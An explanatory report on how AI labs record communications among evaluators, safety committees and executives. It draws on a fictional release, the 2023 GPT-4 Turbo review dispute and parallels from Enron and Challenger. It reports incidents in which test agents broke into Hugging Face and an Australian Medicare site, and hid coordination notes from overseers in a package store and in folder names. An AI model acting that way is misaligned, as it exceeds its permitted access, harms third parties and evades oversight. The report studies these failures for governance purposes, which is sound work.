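# Keeping records of what evaluators, safety committees and leaders at AI labs tell one another

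## What passes between evaluators, safety committees and leaders before a model is released?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test each of their new large AI models for dangerous abilities before they offer it to the public. The evaluators usually report to a committee or a senior officer, who advises the company's executives, and the executives decide whether to release the model, hold it back or add protections. A board may review the decision. These groups share evidence in memos, slides, chat messages and meetings. An auditor, regulator or court that later asks why the company released the model depends on whatever records of these exchanges remain.

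A lab publishes its rules for this process in a safety framework, which covers the capabilities it tests for and what must happen when a model reaches a certain level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In a safety evaluation, an evaluator might give a model a set of computer systems to break into, or ask it to troubleshoot the laboratory steps for making a pathogen, and score the results. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model the framework covers. When it wants to check what the automated scores suggest, it adds "deep dives", which can involve human experts, outside testers or laboratory studies.

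A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in advance, at which the lab must have stronger protections in place. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it deploys the model. At Critical, a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, and the safeguards must already be in place during development. No test measures either level directly, so the evaluation team picks a test score beforehand as a sign that the model may have crossed the threshold, and people must then judge whether it has.

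Evaluators also use judgement in elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill, or because the testers gave it too little time or poor tools, or used a version trained to refuse. OpenAI tests with the strongest system settings, a variant that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). Even then, it regards a result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A low score is therefore hard to interpret without a record of how hard the testers tried.

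### One release, from test plan to system card

The release below is fictional, but its steps follow OpenAI's framework. The account of what is left out at each step is an inference based on the form of the documents, not on information from inside a lab.

A lab hopes to release a model in three weeks. Its evaluation team writes a test plan with fifty hacking tasks, one attempt at each, and a two-hour limit. Solving thirty tasks would suggest a High capability. The plan leaves out most of the reasons for these choices. To learn why the team chose thirty rather than twenty-five, or which tests it dropped for lack of time, a reader would have to find the planning thread or ask someone who remembers.

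On the first run the model solves 22 tasks. An evaluator who reads the transcripts notices that in ten of the 28 failures, the model ran out of time while apparently making progress. She reruns two of these with a longer limit, and the model solves both. She writes in the team's chat channel that the test is probably underestimating the model, and a colleague replies that there is no time to rerun the other eight. These interim findings reach almost nobody. The evaluation log, which holds the technical output of the runs (prompts, responses, scores and settings), now covers 52 attempts, but it does not include her opinion or the reason the reruns stopped at two.

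The results memo comes next. OpenAI's version is the Capabilities Report, which contains the scores and "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation". In the fictional case, the memo reports a score of 24 out of 50, below the threshold of 30, and adds that time limits may have affected some tasks. Because the memo replaces "eight" with "some", a reader can no longer work out that eight more successes would raise the score to 32, above the threshold.

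Real memos do carry such caveats. In an October 2024 entry on its public page of safety framework updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and taking the best. Anthropic had disclosed the gap in its internal Capability Report and believed the risk of substantially underestimating the model's capabilities was low. The page doesn't show who formed that view or whether anyone contested it.

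If the model has crossed a threshold, or looks likely to, the committee needs a second paper, on safeguards. OpenAI asks that this paper match each way severe harm could occur to a protection, give evidence that the protections work, assess the risk that remains with them in place (residual risk), and state any notable limits of the information.

The committee asks most of its questions aloud. One member asks how many of the timed-out tasks the model might have solved. The evaluator says perhaps all eight, but she would need another week to find out. Another member thinks the threshold of thirty was cautious to begin with. If anyone takes minutes, they might record only that "the committee discussed elicitation". This is probably the step with the poorest records relative to its importance, because it is where the people with the evidence meet the people with influence.

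The committee then makes a recommendation. At OpenAI, it can find the safeguards sufficient and recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. In this case, it recommends releasing the model with extra monitoring and rerunning the eight tasks within a month. One member wanted the rerun done before release. At OpenAI, the chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so a divided committee can still send leaders a single recommendation, and they may not hear her view.

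The chief executive reads a page and approves the release. Launch dates, rivals and cost may all have influenced the decision without being recorded beside the safety evidence, and "within a month" has become "after launch". The executive could also have rejected the committee's recommendation. OpenAI lets its leadership do this, or decide without the committee taking part, since the committee has no power to "filibuster". A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. If an override happens in a phone call, outsiders may see only a released model, as they would after a routine approval.

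The board learns from a few slides that the score was below the threshold, the committee was in favour and leadership approved. The directors have never heard of the eight tasks, so they are unlikely to ask about them. Finally, the lab publishes a system card, a public document describing the model's testing, which gives a success rate of 48% and reports that no threshold was crossed. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and its reasoning for a deployment, but reserves the right to redact or summarise to protect intellectual property or safety. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was publishing the "external-facing version" of a report on sabotage risks from its model Claude Opus 4.6, a phrase that suggests insiders had a different version.

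Nobody in this story hides anything. A chief executive cannot read 52 transcripts, and each writer shortens the account for a busier reader. But the most important doubt never appears in writing beyond the chat channel.

OpenAI took GPT-5 through a chain of this kind in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety policies, has summarised the process from the model's system card. The results of automated tests and deep dives, some by outsiders, went into a Capabilities Report. OpenAI's committee concluded that the "Thinking" version had reached a High threshold, and the company's Preparedness Team compiled a Safeguards Report on protections that third parties had tried to defeat. The summary shows which documents were passed on and in what order, but not what the committee asked or whether its members agreed.

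Release is also no longer the only decision that calls for a safety review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three stages (research in sealed-off environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders) and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results. A single model may therefore go through several rounds of memos, questions and approvals before the public hears of it.

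### Who fills the roles

OpenAI's committee is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different functions. It advises leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, who also appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair. Leadership accepts residual risk and makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which the company announced in May 2024, sits above leadership. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments, authorized that committee to delay a release until it has resolved safety concerns. Under the Preparedness Framework, the board can also reverse a decision.

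Parts of this structure were changing in late 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In that breach, OpenAI's own models attacked another company during testing. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). The dispute matters here because that team compiled the Safeguards Report for GPT-5.

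In its November post, OpenAI named the same two governance bodies, with the board committee now under the OpenAI Foundation. But the post said determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework has the group review every deployment in scope. The looser wording could be casual drafting, or it could mean that some decisions are now made without the group's review.

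OpenAI also has a second board to brief, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets Californian and European law, gives them oversight for EU purposes. OpenAI (2026) published the document on 28 May and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision together. According to the Future of Life Institute, the decision then went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In that version, Anthropic also committed to keeping the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to make sure the company designs the policy well and carries it out. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had amended it three times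 by the end of May, so the joint decision is best read as the 2025 arrangement.

An unusual part of Anthropic's process is its Trust, whose trustees Anthropic (2026) describes as independent of management and investors, with no equity in the company. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that they can appoint a majority of the board and that they advise leadership on major decisions about AI risk. In October 2026 it listed the economist Ben Bernanke, the security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs among the trustees. Since April 2026 Anthropic has had to brief the Trust regularly. The Trust can also request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all its deployed models, and it approves the choice of reviewers. Briefings are condensed, so the right to request a review at least gives the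 trustees a way to look beyond them.

Google DeepMind spreads the work across councils. When a model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the response plan. The Future of Life Institute lists the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as the possible bodies. It took the list from version 2.0 of Google's framework even though version 3.0 had appeared in September 2025, so the list may be out of date. The list is also open-ended, so an outsider could not tell from it which council had considered a given model or whose minutes to ask for.

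### Logs, communications, decision records and system cards

A model has at least four kinds of documentation, each written to answer different questions, though people often speak of them as one thing.

| Kind of record | What it contains | In the fictional release |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation log | Prompts, model responses, scores, settings | 52 attempts, two of them with a longer time limit |
| Decision-relevant communications | Messages, memos, questions, advice and objections that bear on the decision | The evaluator's warning; her answer about the eight tasks |
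| Decision record | A short dated statement of what was decided, by whom and why | The approval, one member's objection, the promised rerun |
| System card | The company's public account of the model and its testing | 48% of tasks solved, no threshold crossed |

An investigator with the complete log and the system card can confirm that the 48% figure is correct. With patience, she can also find the ten attempts that ran out of time and see that somebody repeated two of them. But she can't tell whether the committee knew. The evaluators may never have raised the problem, or they may have raised it and leadership knowingly accepted the risk, or a committee member may have objected and been overruled. These possibilities have very different implications for how well the company governs itself, and only the communications and the decision record can show which one happened.

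On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards from within. This is its first programme of embedded assessors. According to the company, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, what each assessor receives depends on its needs and can include model checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and discussions with the researchers responsible.

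Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, that none of the assessors can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. If Apollo is approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved, it must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

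The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

The four groups are there to test claims about models and safeguards, and technical access matters most for that. Under the same terms, someone trying to learn how OpenAI reached a particular decision would be much worse off, because they could read plenty of technical evidence but would need permission to access the conversations.

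## What has gone wrong at AI labs when such exchanges were missing, late or disputed?

Outsiders rarely see what evaluators, committees and executives tell one another. OpenAI is a partial exception, because a lawsuit, a hacking incident and an Australian inquiry have each revealed some of its internal dealings. The cases below therefore all come from OpenAI, but they do not show that it keeps worse records than its rivals. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

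### The dispute over reviewing GPT-4 Turbo, 2023

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft shared a Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models before release. That November OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and more capable version of its main model. Keach Hagey's 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal, *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, reports that chief executive Sam Altman told chief technology officer Mira Murati that the legal department had said the model did not need the board's review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that.

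Murati has since described such an exchange under oath. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued the company and Altman in 2024, accusing them of betraying its non-profit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. In a video deposition shown to jurors, Murati testified that Altman had falsely claimed the legal department had excused a new model from the safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She complained more broadly that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

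OpenAI's directors learned of the exchange from a document prepared for them by Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a fellow director. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year. Hagey reports that the document gave dozens of examples of alleged lies and other bad conduct, including the GPT-4 Turbo exchange, and supported them largely with screenshots from Murati's Slack. Sutskever said in a deposition in October 2025 that he sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned as chief executive less than a week later.

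These messages reached the board because one executive had taken screenshots, and the directors saw a selection made by a colleague who already doubted Altman. Nobody had written the messages to document a safety decision. Fortune (2026) reported that jurors at trial also saw private messages, in this case texts that Altman and Murati had exchanged during his removal. Such messages can show what one person told another, but later readers see only what someone kept, often without the surrounding conversation.

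Hagey describes two earlier episodes that had worried the directors. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that the safety panel had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Nobody mentioned this during a six-hour board meeting, and the independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them on the way out. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also lists the deployment in India among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the board lacked "a high degree of confidence that we were informed", according to Courthouse News.

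Toner could check Altman's claim about the three additions to GPT-4 because the panel's approvals left some trace. For GPT-4 Turbo, Hagey mentions no written ruling from the lawyers that Murati could have checked. She asked the lawyer what he had said and ended up with two incompatible answers.

OpenAI interprets the events of 2023 differently. In March 2024 it announced that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the old board acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security. At the trial, the company argued that Musk mainly wanted to undermine a competitor to his own AI business, Bloomberg Government reported. Its lawyers also got Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, to say that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach was superior to that of Musk's company, according to TechCrunch. Altman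 testified that Musk had sought control of OpenAI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). None of these replies addresses what the lawyers told Altman about the model.

Murati's testimony is the best evidence of what Altman told her, but weaker evidence of what he believed at the time. He may have known that he had no clearance, or he may have mistaken a lawyer's remark about a narrower question for clearance of the whole model. The jury didn't need to decide which, because Musk's suit was about OpenAI's non-profit mission. A short email from the legal department would have shown whether the clearance existed, whatever Altman believed.

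### The unheeded signals of May to July 2026

The hacking incident left a much better record of events, but the people who needed the information still did not get it in time. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that can use tools and act over many steps) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to find the answers to a hacking test called ExploitGym. The agents had been leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI provided for installing tools. Staff came to call this improvised system a message board.

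In the technical report that it published in August, OpenAI described several points at which its own people noticed part of the problem.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | Responders traced a network alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
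| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of Artifactory | They took it offline, preserved its storage, and brought a rebuilt version into service |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to evidence linking the agents to the Hugging Face attack | They stopped the ExploitGym runs and told Hugging Face |

The decisive communication gap came on 5 and 6 July when, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. Responders had identified the board nine days earlier, and an internal team had seen an agent using it almost six weeks earlier.

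Because the leaders had only the July evidence, they treated the problem as a compromised piece of software. OpenAI removed the shared password, blocked the vulnerable routes and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer. It restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July the agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board, this time by hiding notes in the names of folders. The attack on Hugging Face began three days later. If the leaders had known that agents had been coordinating across separate tests since May, they would have had a reason to ask whether the next agents would do the same, and perhaps to keep the evaluations switched off until they had an answer, but we can only guess whether they would have done so.

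A panel set up by the United Nations looked at the incident in September. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises its finding that engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Judging by OpenAI's table of events, this is slightly too simple. The responders on 27 June already knew that the agents were using the store both to communicate and to move through the network, which was a large part of the eventual explanation. But they apparently did not know what the May team had seen, or had no reason to take their own finding to someone more senior.

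OpenAI was also slow to recognise the attack as its own. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. In its first public account, dated 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not say when. According to people familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed nothing until well after the threat was contained. When Reuters reported a similar delay, OpenAI replied that the story had "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, a blog post by the security company Gridinsoft.

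The August report settled most of this argument, largely in favour of the anonymous sources. It dates the alert to 19 July and the connection with Hugging Face to 20 July, about a week after the hacking ended. It also discloses the observations from May and June, which OpenAI had left out of its July post. OpenAI now accepts, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

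OpenAI's report does not explain how the signal got lost among its staff. In its account of 26 May, OpenAI does not name the team, say whether the team wrote anything down or identify anyone the team told. For 27 June, the report gives the on-call advice but not the reasons for it, and doesn't mention whether anybody disagreed. METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, examined how the agents behaved, not who told whom. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that a group of state attorneys general has told OpenAI to preserve its records, so the missing material may still exist.

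### The Medicare portal, June to November 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its older test and training runs for similar behaviour and found a break-in at an Australian government website. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an unreleased agent was researching public spending on medicines. When ordinary means failed, it hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a site with figures on the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

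The best source for what followed is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, Australia's minister for government services, released in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on them. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after documenting it.

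OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it that day. The cybersecurity team found it during a routine sweep of the inbox on the afternoon of 11 September, began checking the claim after the weekend, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity officials heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

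The tone of the message may not have helped. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* quotes parts of it. The message opens by notifying the agency of a vulnerability "identified during our review of OpenAI model activity", offers a briefing and signs off with "Best". It explained after the opening that an OpenAI model had got into the server, but someone skimming a public inbox could easily have taken the opening for an ordinary bug report rather than a foreign company's report that its own system had broken into a government service.

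On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company was sorry and its response had not been good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman declined to attend. Kwon said OpenAI had learnt that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", which suggests that the company had delayed while it tried to find out more. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company also conceded that its initial responses "fell short". Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately in future, and said it was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025.

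The tabled papers settle the date of the email and show in detail how the Australian government handled it, but they reveal much less about OpenAI's side. The date of discovery is uncertain because TechRadar gives both July and mid-August, and the papers establish only that a note existed by 12 August. It is still unclear who read that note, whether anyone pressed for an earlier warning, and who chose a public inbox. The hearing gave the public only an apology and a few dates. The other details came from the recipient's emails, which became public because the government kept them and a senator asked for them.

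### Missing records, undelivered records and conflicting accounts

Better record-keeping would have helped with some of these problems far more than with others.

**No record existed.** The supposed legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo is the most likely example, since the account of the dispute includes no written ruling. The reasons for the on-call advice of 27 June may also have gone unrecorded. But outsiders cannot tell whether a record was never made or only never published, and OpenAI may hold a full note of that day's reasoning.

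This is the easiest problem to fix, because a sentence or two would usually be enough. The main benefit is to whoever later tries to find out what happened. Writing can also help at the time, if it makes people examine their reasoning more closely. An on-call engineer who has to finish the sentence "this run can safely continue because" might notice that she cannot explain why the agents are leaving one another notes. This second benefit is plausible, but neither of the 2026 incidents provides evidence for or against it.

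**A record existed but did not reach the person deciding.** This explains most of what went wrong in 2026. Responders identified the message board in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it. OpenAI had a note on the Medicare break-in by 12 August, but the Australian agency that could fix the flaw received nothing until September, and the warning then went unread for a day and a half. The 2022 test in India is another example if anyone at OpenAI had written down that Microsoft skipped the review, since the directors heard of it only by chance.

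Keeping more records would have done little about this, and might have made it worse. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in in August by going back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It could do this because it had kept the technical traces, but evidently nobody had noticed what they contained in the almost two months since June.

Most of OpenAI's reforms after the Hugging Face attack address the lack of a rule about who must be told of a problem, and how soon. OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and if the responding teams cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also working out which behaviours people must escalate and who has the authority to stop a run.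 The company estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate when it already knew what to look for.

Records can give such a rule modest support. If a warning names a recipient who must acknowledge it by a certain time, people can see when that person hasn't replied. The email of 10 September named no recipient, and it seems no one at OpenAI checked that the agency had read it.

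**Accounts of a conversation conflicted.** The clear example is the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, where a better record would probably have prevented most of the trouble. If the safety panel had required either its own approval or a written exemption from the legal department before release, Murati would have had a document to ask for. Such a rule makes a false claim easy to discover, as Toner found when she asked for proof of the three approvals, but it cannot stop an executive from misunderstanding a lawyer or lying about what the lawyer said.

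The timing of the record matters. A memo that one side writes after a quarrel is another version of events, and Sutskever's document was partly that, though it was useful to the directors. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a lab should record a consequential decision before acting on it, including who challenged it and what they said. They warn that if someone adds the objection later, the file will show that dissent was heard but not that it could have changed anything. They also point out that a record alone makes people answerable but imposes no consequences on them.

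Even perfect records would not have prevented some mistakes. On 27 June the on-call staff had the central fact, that agents in a hacking test were coordinating through a system meant for installing software, and they judged that the test could go on. If they had written down their reason, OpenAI could have found out later whether they lacked information or misread what they had.

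## What have auditing, spaceflight and finance learned from keeping, or losing, such records?

Auditors, space agencies and stockbrokers had trouble with missing, undelivered and disputed records long before AI labs did. Official inquiries have examined some of their worst failures in far more detail than anyone has yet examined a lab's. The four cases below are analogies that show how people treat warnings and records under pressure, but they are not evidence of what happens inside an AI company.

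### Auditing after Enron

An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives investors an opinion on them. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that overstated its profits and kept debts off its books. On 16 October 2001 Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million, and it filed for bankruptcy less than two months later.

On 9 October one of Andersen's in-house lawyers noted that an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, was "highly probable", according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Reverses Criminal Conviction of Arthur Andersen for Destroying Documents*. She and a colleague repeatedly reminded staff to follow the firm's retention policy, which called for destroying audit documents that did not belong in the permanent file. Staff then destroyed large quantities of paper and electronic records. They stopped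 in early November, after the SEC served a subpoena and the lead partner's secretary wrote "No more shredding" in an email, as Mondaq's *Arthur Andersen's Victory Too Little Too Late* recounts.

A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, as SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States* reports. The episode is therefore better evidence about retention policies than about crime. Andersen had an ordinary policy for discarding old files, and its staff began applying it with unusual vigor just as the files became important.

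Congress found that existing law did not clearly forbid this. *The Corporate and Criminal Fraud Accountability Act of 2002* (2002), the Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, said that no statute clearly required accountants to keep even their most basic work papers. Some provisions made it a crime to persuade someone else to destroy documents, but not to destroy them oneself. Section 802 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in July 2002, addressed both gaps. It made destroying or fabricating evidence to obstruct a federal investigation a felony, punishable by up to 20 years in prison (Congressional Record, 2002). It also made wilfully failing to preserve audit papers a separate crime, and required the SEC to decide which other audit records firms must keep.

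The SEC responded with Rule 2-06 of Regulation S-X, printed in the eCFR as *Retention of audit and review records*. It requires accountants to keep records for seven years after an audit if the records were created, sent or received in connection with the audit and contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data related to it. These can include emails as well as formal memos. Accountants must keep them even if they contradict the final conclusion on a significant matter.

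The duty to keep records that contradicted an auditor's report was new. The only records that existing standards had explicitly required auditors to keep were those that supported their reports, which are of limited use to someone investigating whether a report was wrong. The SEC's *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews* (2003), which explains the rule, quotes a comment that state officials had often complained of receiving only the supporting documents.

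The SEC first proposed that accounting firms keep anything that might "cast doubt" on their conclusions. Firms objected that this would cover typing errors and passing remarks, and one commenter feared it would discourage auditors from asking legitimate questions. The SEC dropped the phrase and limited the duty to significant matters. Based on its explanations, an auditor's material can be sorted roughly as follows.

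| Material | Must the firm keep it? |
|---|---|
| A memo from the firm's national office criticising the client's accounting | Yes |
| A note of how colleagues resolved a difference in professional judgement | Yes |
| Superseded drafts, notes of preliminary thinking, duplicates and voicemails | Only if they contain information at odds with the final conclusion on a significant matter |
| Client records that the auditor read on the client's premises but did not add to the file | No |

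Under a similar rule, a lab would have had to keep the chat message from the fictional evaluator who thought her hacking test underestimated the model. She sent it in connection with the test, it contained an opinion, and it contradicted the reported result on a point that might have moved the model across a threshold. The SEC does not count it as a difference in professional judgement when people change their preliminary views as fuller data arrives. The lab could argue that her message was such a preliminary view, but she never changed her mind, and no fuller data arrived before the release.

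The SEC estimated that Rule 2-06 would add no more than one hour of work for each audited public company, or about $1.65 million in total. One accounting firm, commenting on the broader proposal, expected to spend $1 million at the outset and up to $1 million a year after that. It also predicted that lawsuits would raise the annual cost of audits by 5 to 20 percent, a figure the SEC called speculative. All these estimates are for keeping existing records, since the rule doesn't require anyone to write new ones. They are little help in estimating the cost of asking AI evaluators to write more down.

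The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of public companies and inspects their work, requires them to keep written records under its documentation standard, *AS 1215*. An amended version takes effect on 15 December 2026 but leaves the main duties unchanged. The file must contain enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to understand which procedures the team carried out, when and how thoroughly, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. It must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and on what dates. An experienced auditor is one who has a reasonable understanding of auditing and has studied the client's industry.

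If this test applied to AI evaluations, the fictional lab would have to explain why it stopped after two reruns. The PCAOB also expects more documentation for work that requires more judgement, as elicitation does.

AS 1215 requires auditors to document any disagreement about the final conclusion on a significant matter, and the basis for resolving it. A team member who still disagrees should document the disagreement themselves. Dissenters therefore don't have to rely on a colleague's summary of their view, unlike the committee member in the fictional release who wanted the reruns done before launch.

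Auditors must keep the file for each audit for seven years from the date when the client may use the audit report, and must finish assembling it within 14 days of that date. The assembly deadline used to be 45 days (Federal Register, 2024). The PCAOB applied the shorter deadline first to firms that audit more than 100 companies, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, and to all other firms a year later. Bramwell, in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly*, attributes the change to electronic files taking less time to complete and a shorter period leaving less opportunity to alter them improperly.

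After the deadline, nobody may delete anything from the file. An auditor can add material, but must give the date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason for adding it. If a gap in the file later raises doubts about whether the team did some of the work, the auditor cannot settle them with an oral explanation alone, though one may clarify other written evidence. An on-call engineer at OpenAI who was asked about the advice of 27 June would fail this standard if she could offer only her memory.

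A lab that adopts the seven-year period should know that the SEC chose it mainly to match another part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and spare firms two different timetables. The SEC had first proposed five years, and it did not study how long investigators need the records. In 2026 the PCAOB voted to shorten the period for a different set of documents, the records of a firm's quality-control system, from seven years to five, subject to the SEC's approval.

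The SEC expected Rule 2-06 to help investigators and thought it might also improve audits. Both expectations are reasonable, but the SEC gave no measurements to support either.

### Challenger, 1986

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that the decision to launch was also flawed, because the people who made it lacked information that others at NASA and its contractors had.

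Before a shuttle launch, NASA's contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and the certificates went through a series of reviews up to Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight. The commissioners found that, as a matter of procedure, NASA had followed this process for Challenger. But the papers for that launch, which ran to several inches, did not mention the O-ring problem.

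In July 1985, after erosion on an earlier flight showed that a primary seal had failed, NASA placed a formal restriction, called a "launch constraint", on later missions. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Moore nor the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, knew about the constraint or the waivers. An AI lab could repeat this mistake if each new approval omitted the exceptions that staff had made for earlier models.

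Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the O-rings and that the readiness records would prove it. The commissioners found no mention of the O-rings in the review for this flight. Moore had received no warning from the records, but investigators could use them to check Mulloy's recollection, much as Helen Toner checked Sam Altman's claim about the additions to GPT-4.

On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall far below anything they had data for. The forecast for launch time was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. At 5.45 p.m. they raised their concerns in a teleconference with NASA managers.

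Two of those managers understood the call differently. Judson Lovingood, the deputy shuttle project manager at Marshall, heard Thiokol recommend a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only "some questions and issues" that needed examination. Lovingood thought Aldrich should know about the possible delay. Reinartz did not tell him, and later confirmed to the Commission that this was his own decision. If someone had written down Thiokol's recommendation and read it back before the call ended, the two men would probably have discovered their disagreement while it could still affect the launch.

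A second teleconference began at about 8.45 p.m., after Thiokol had faxed its charts. The company first recommended in writing against launching below 53 degrees. Its management then reversed that recommendation while its engineers continued to object. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, those who decided to launch did not know about the original recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. The commissioners thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

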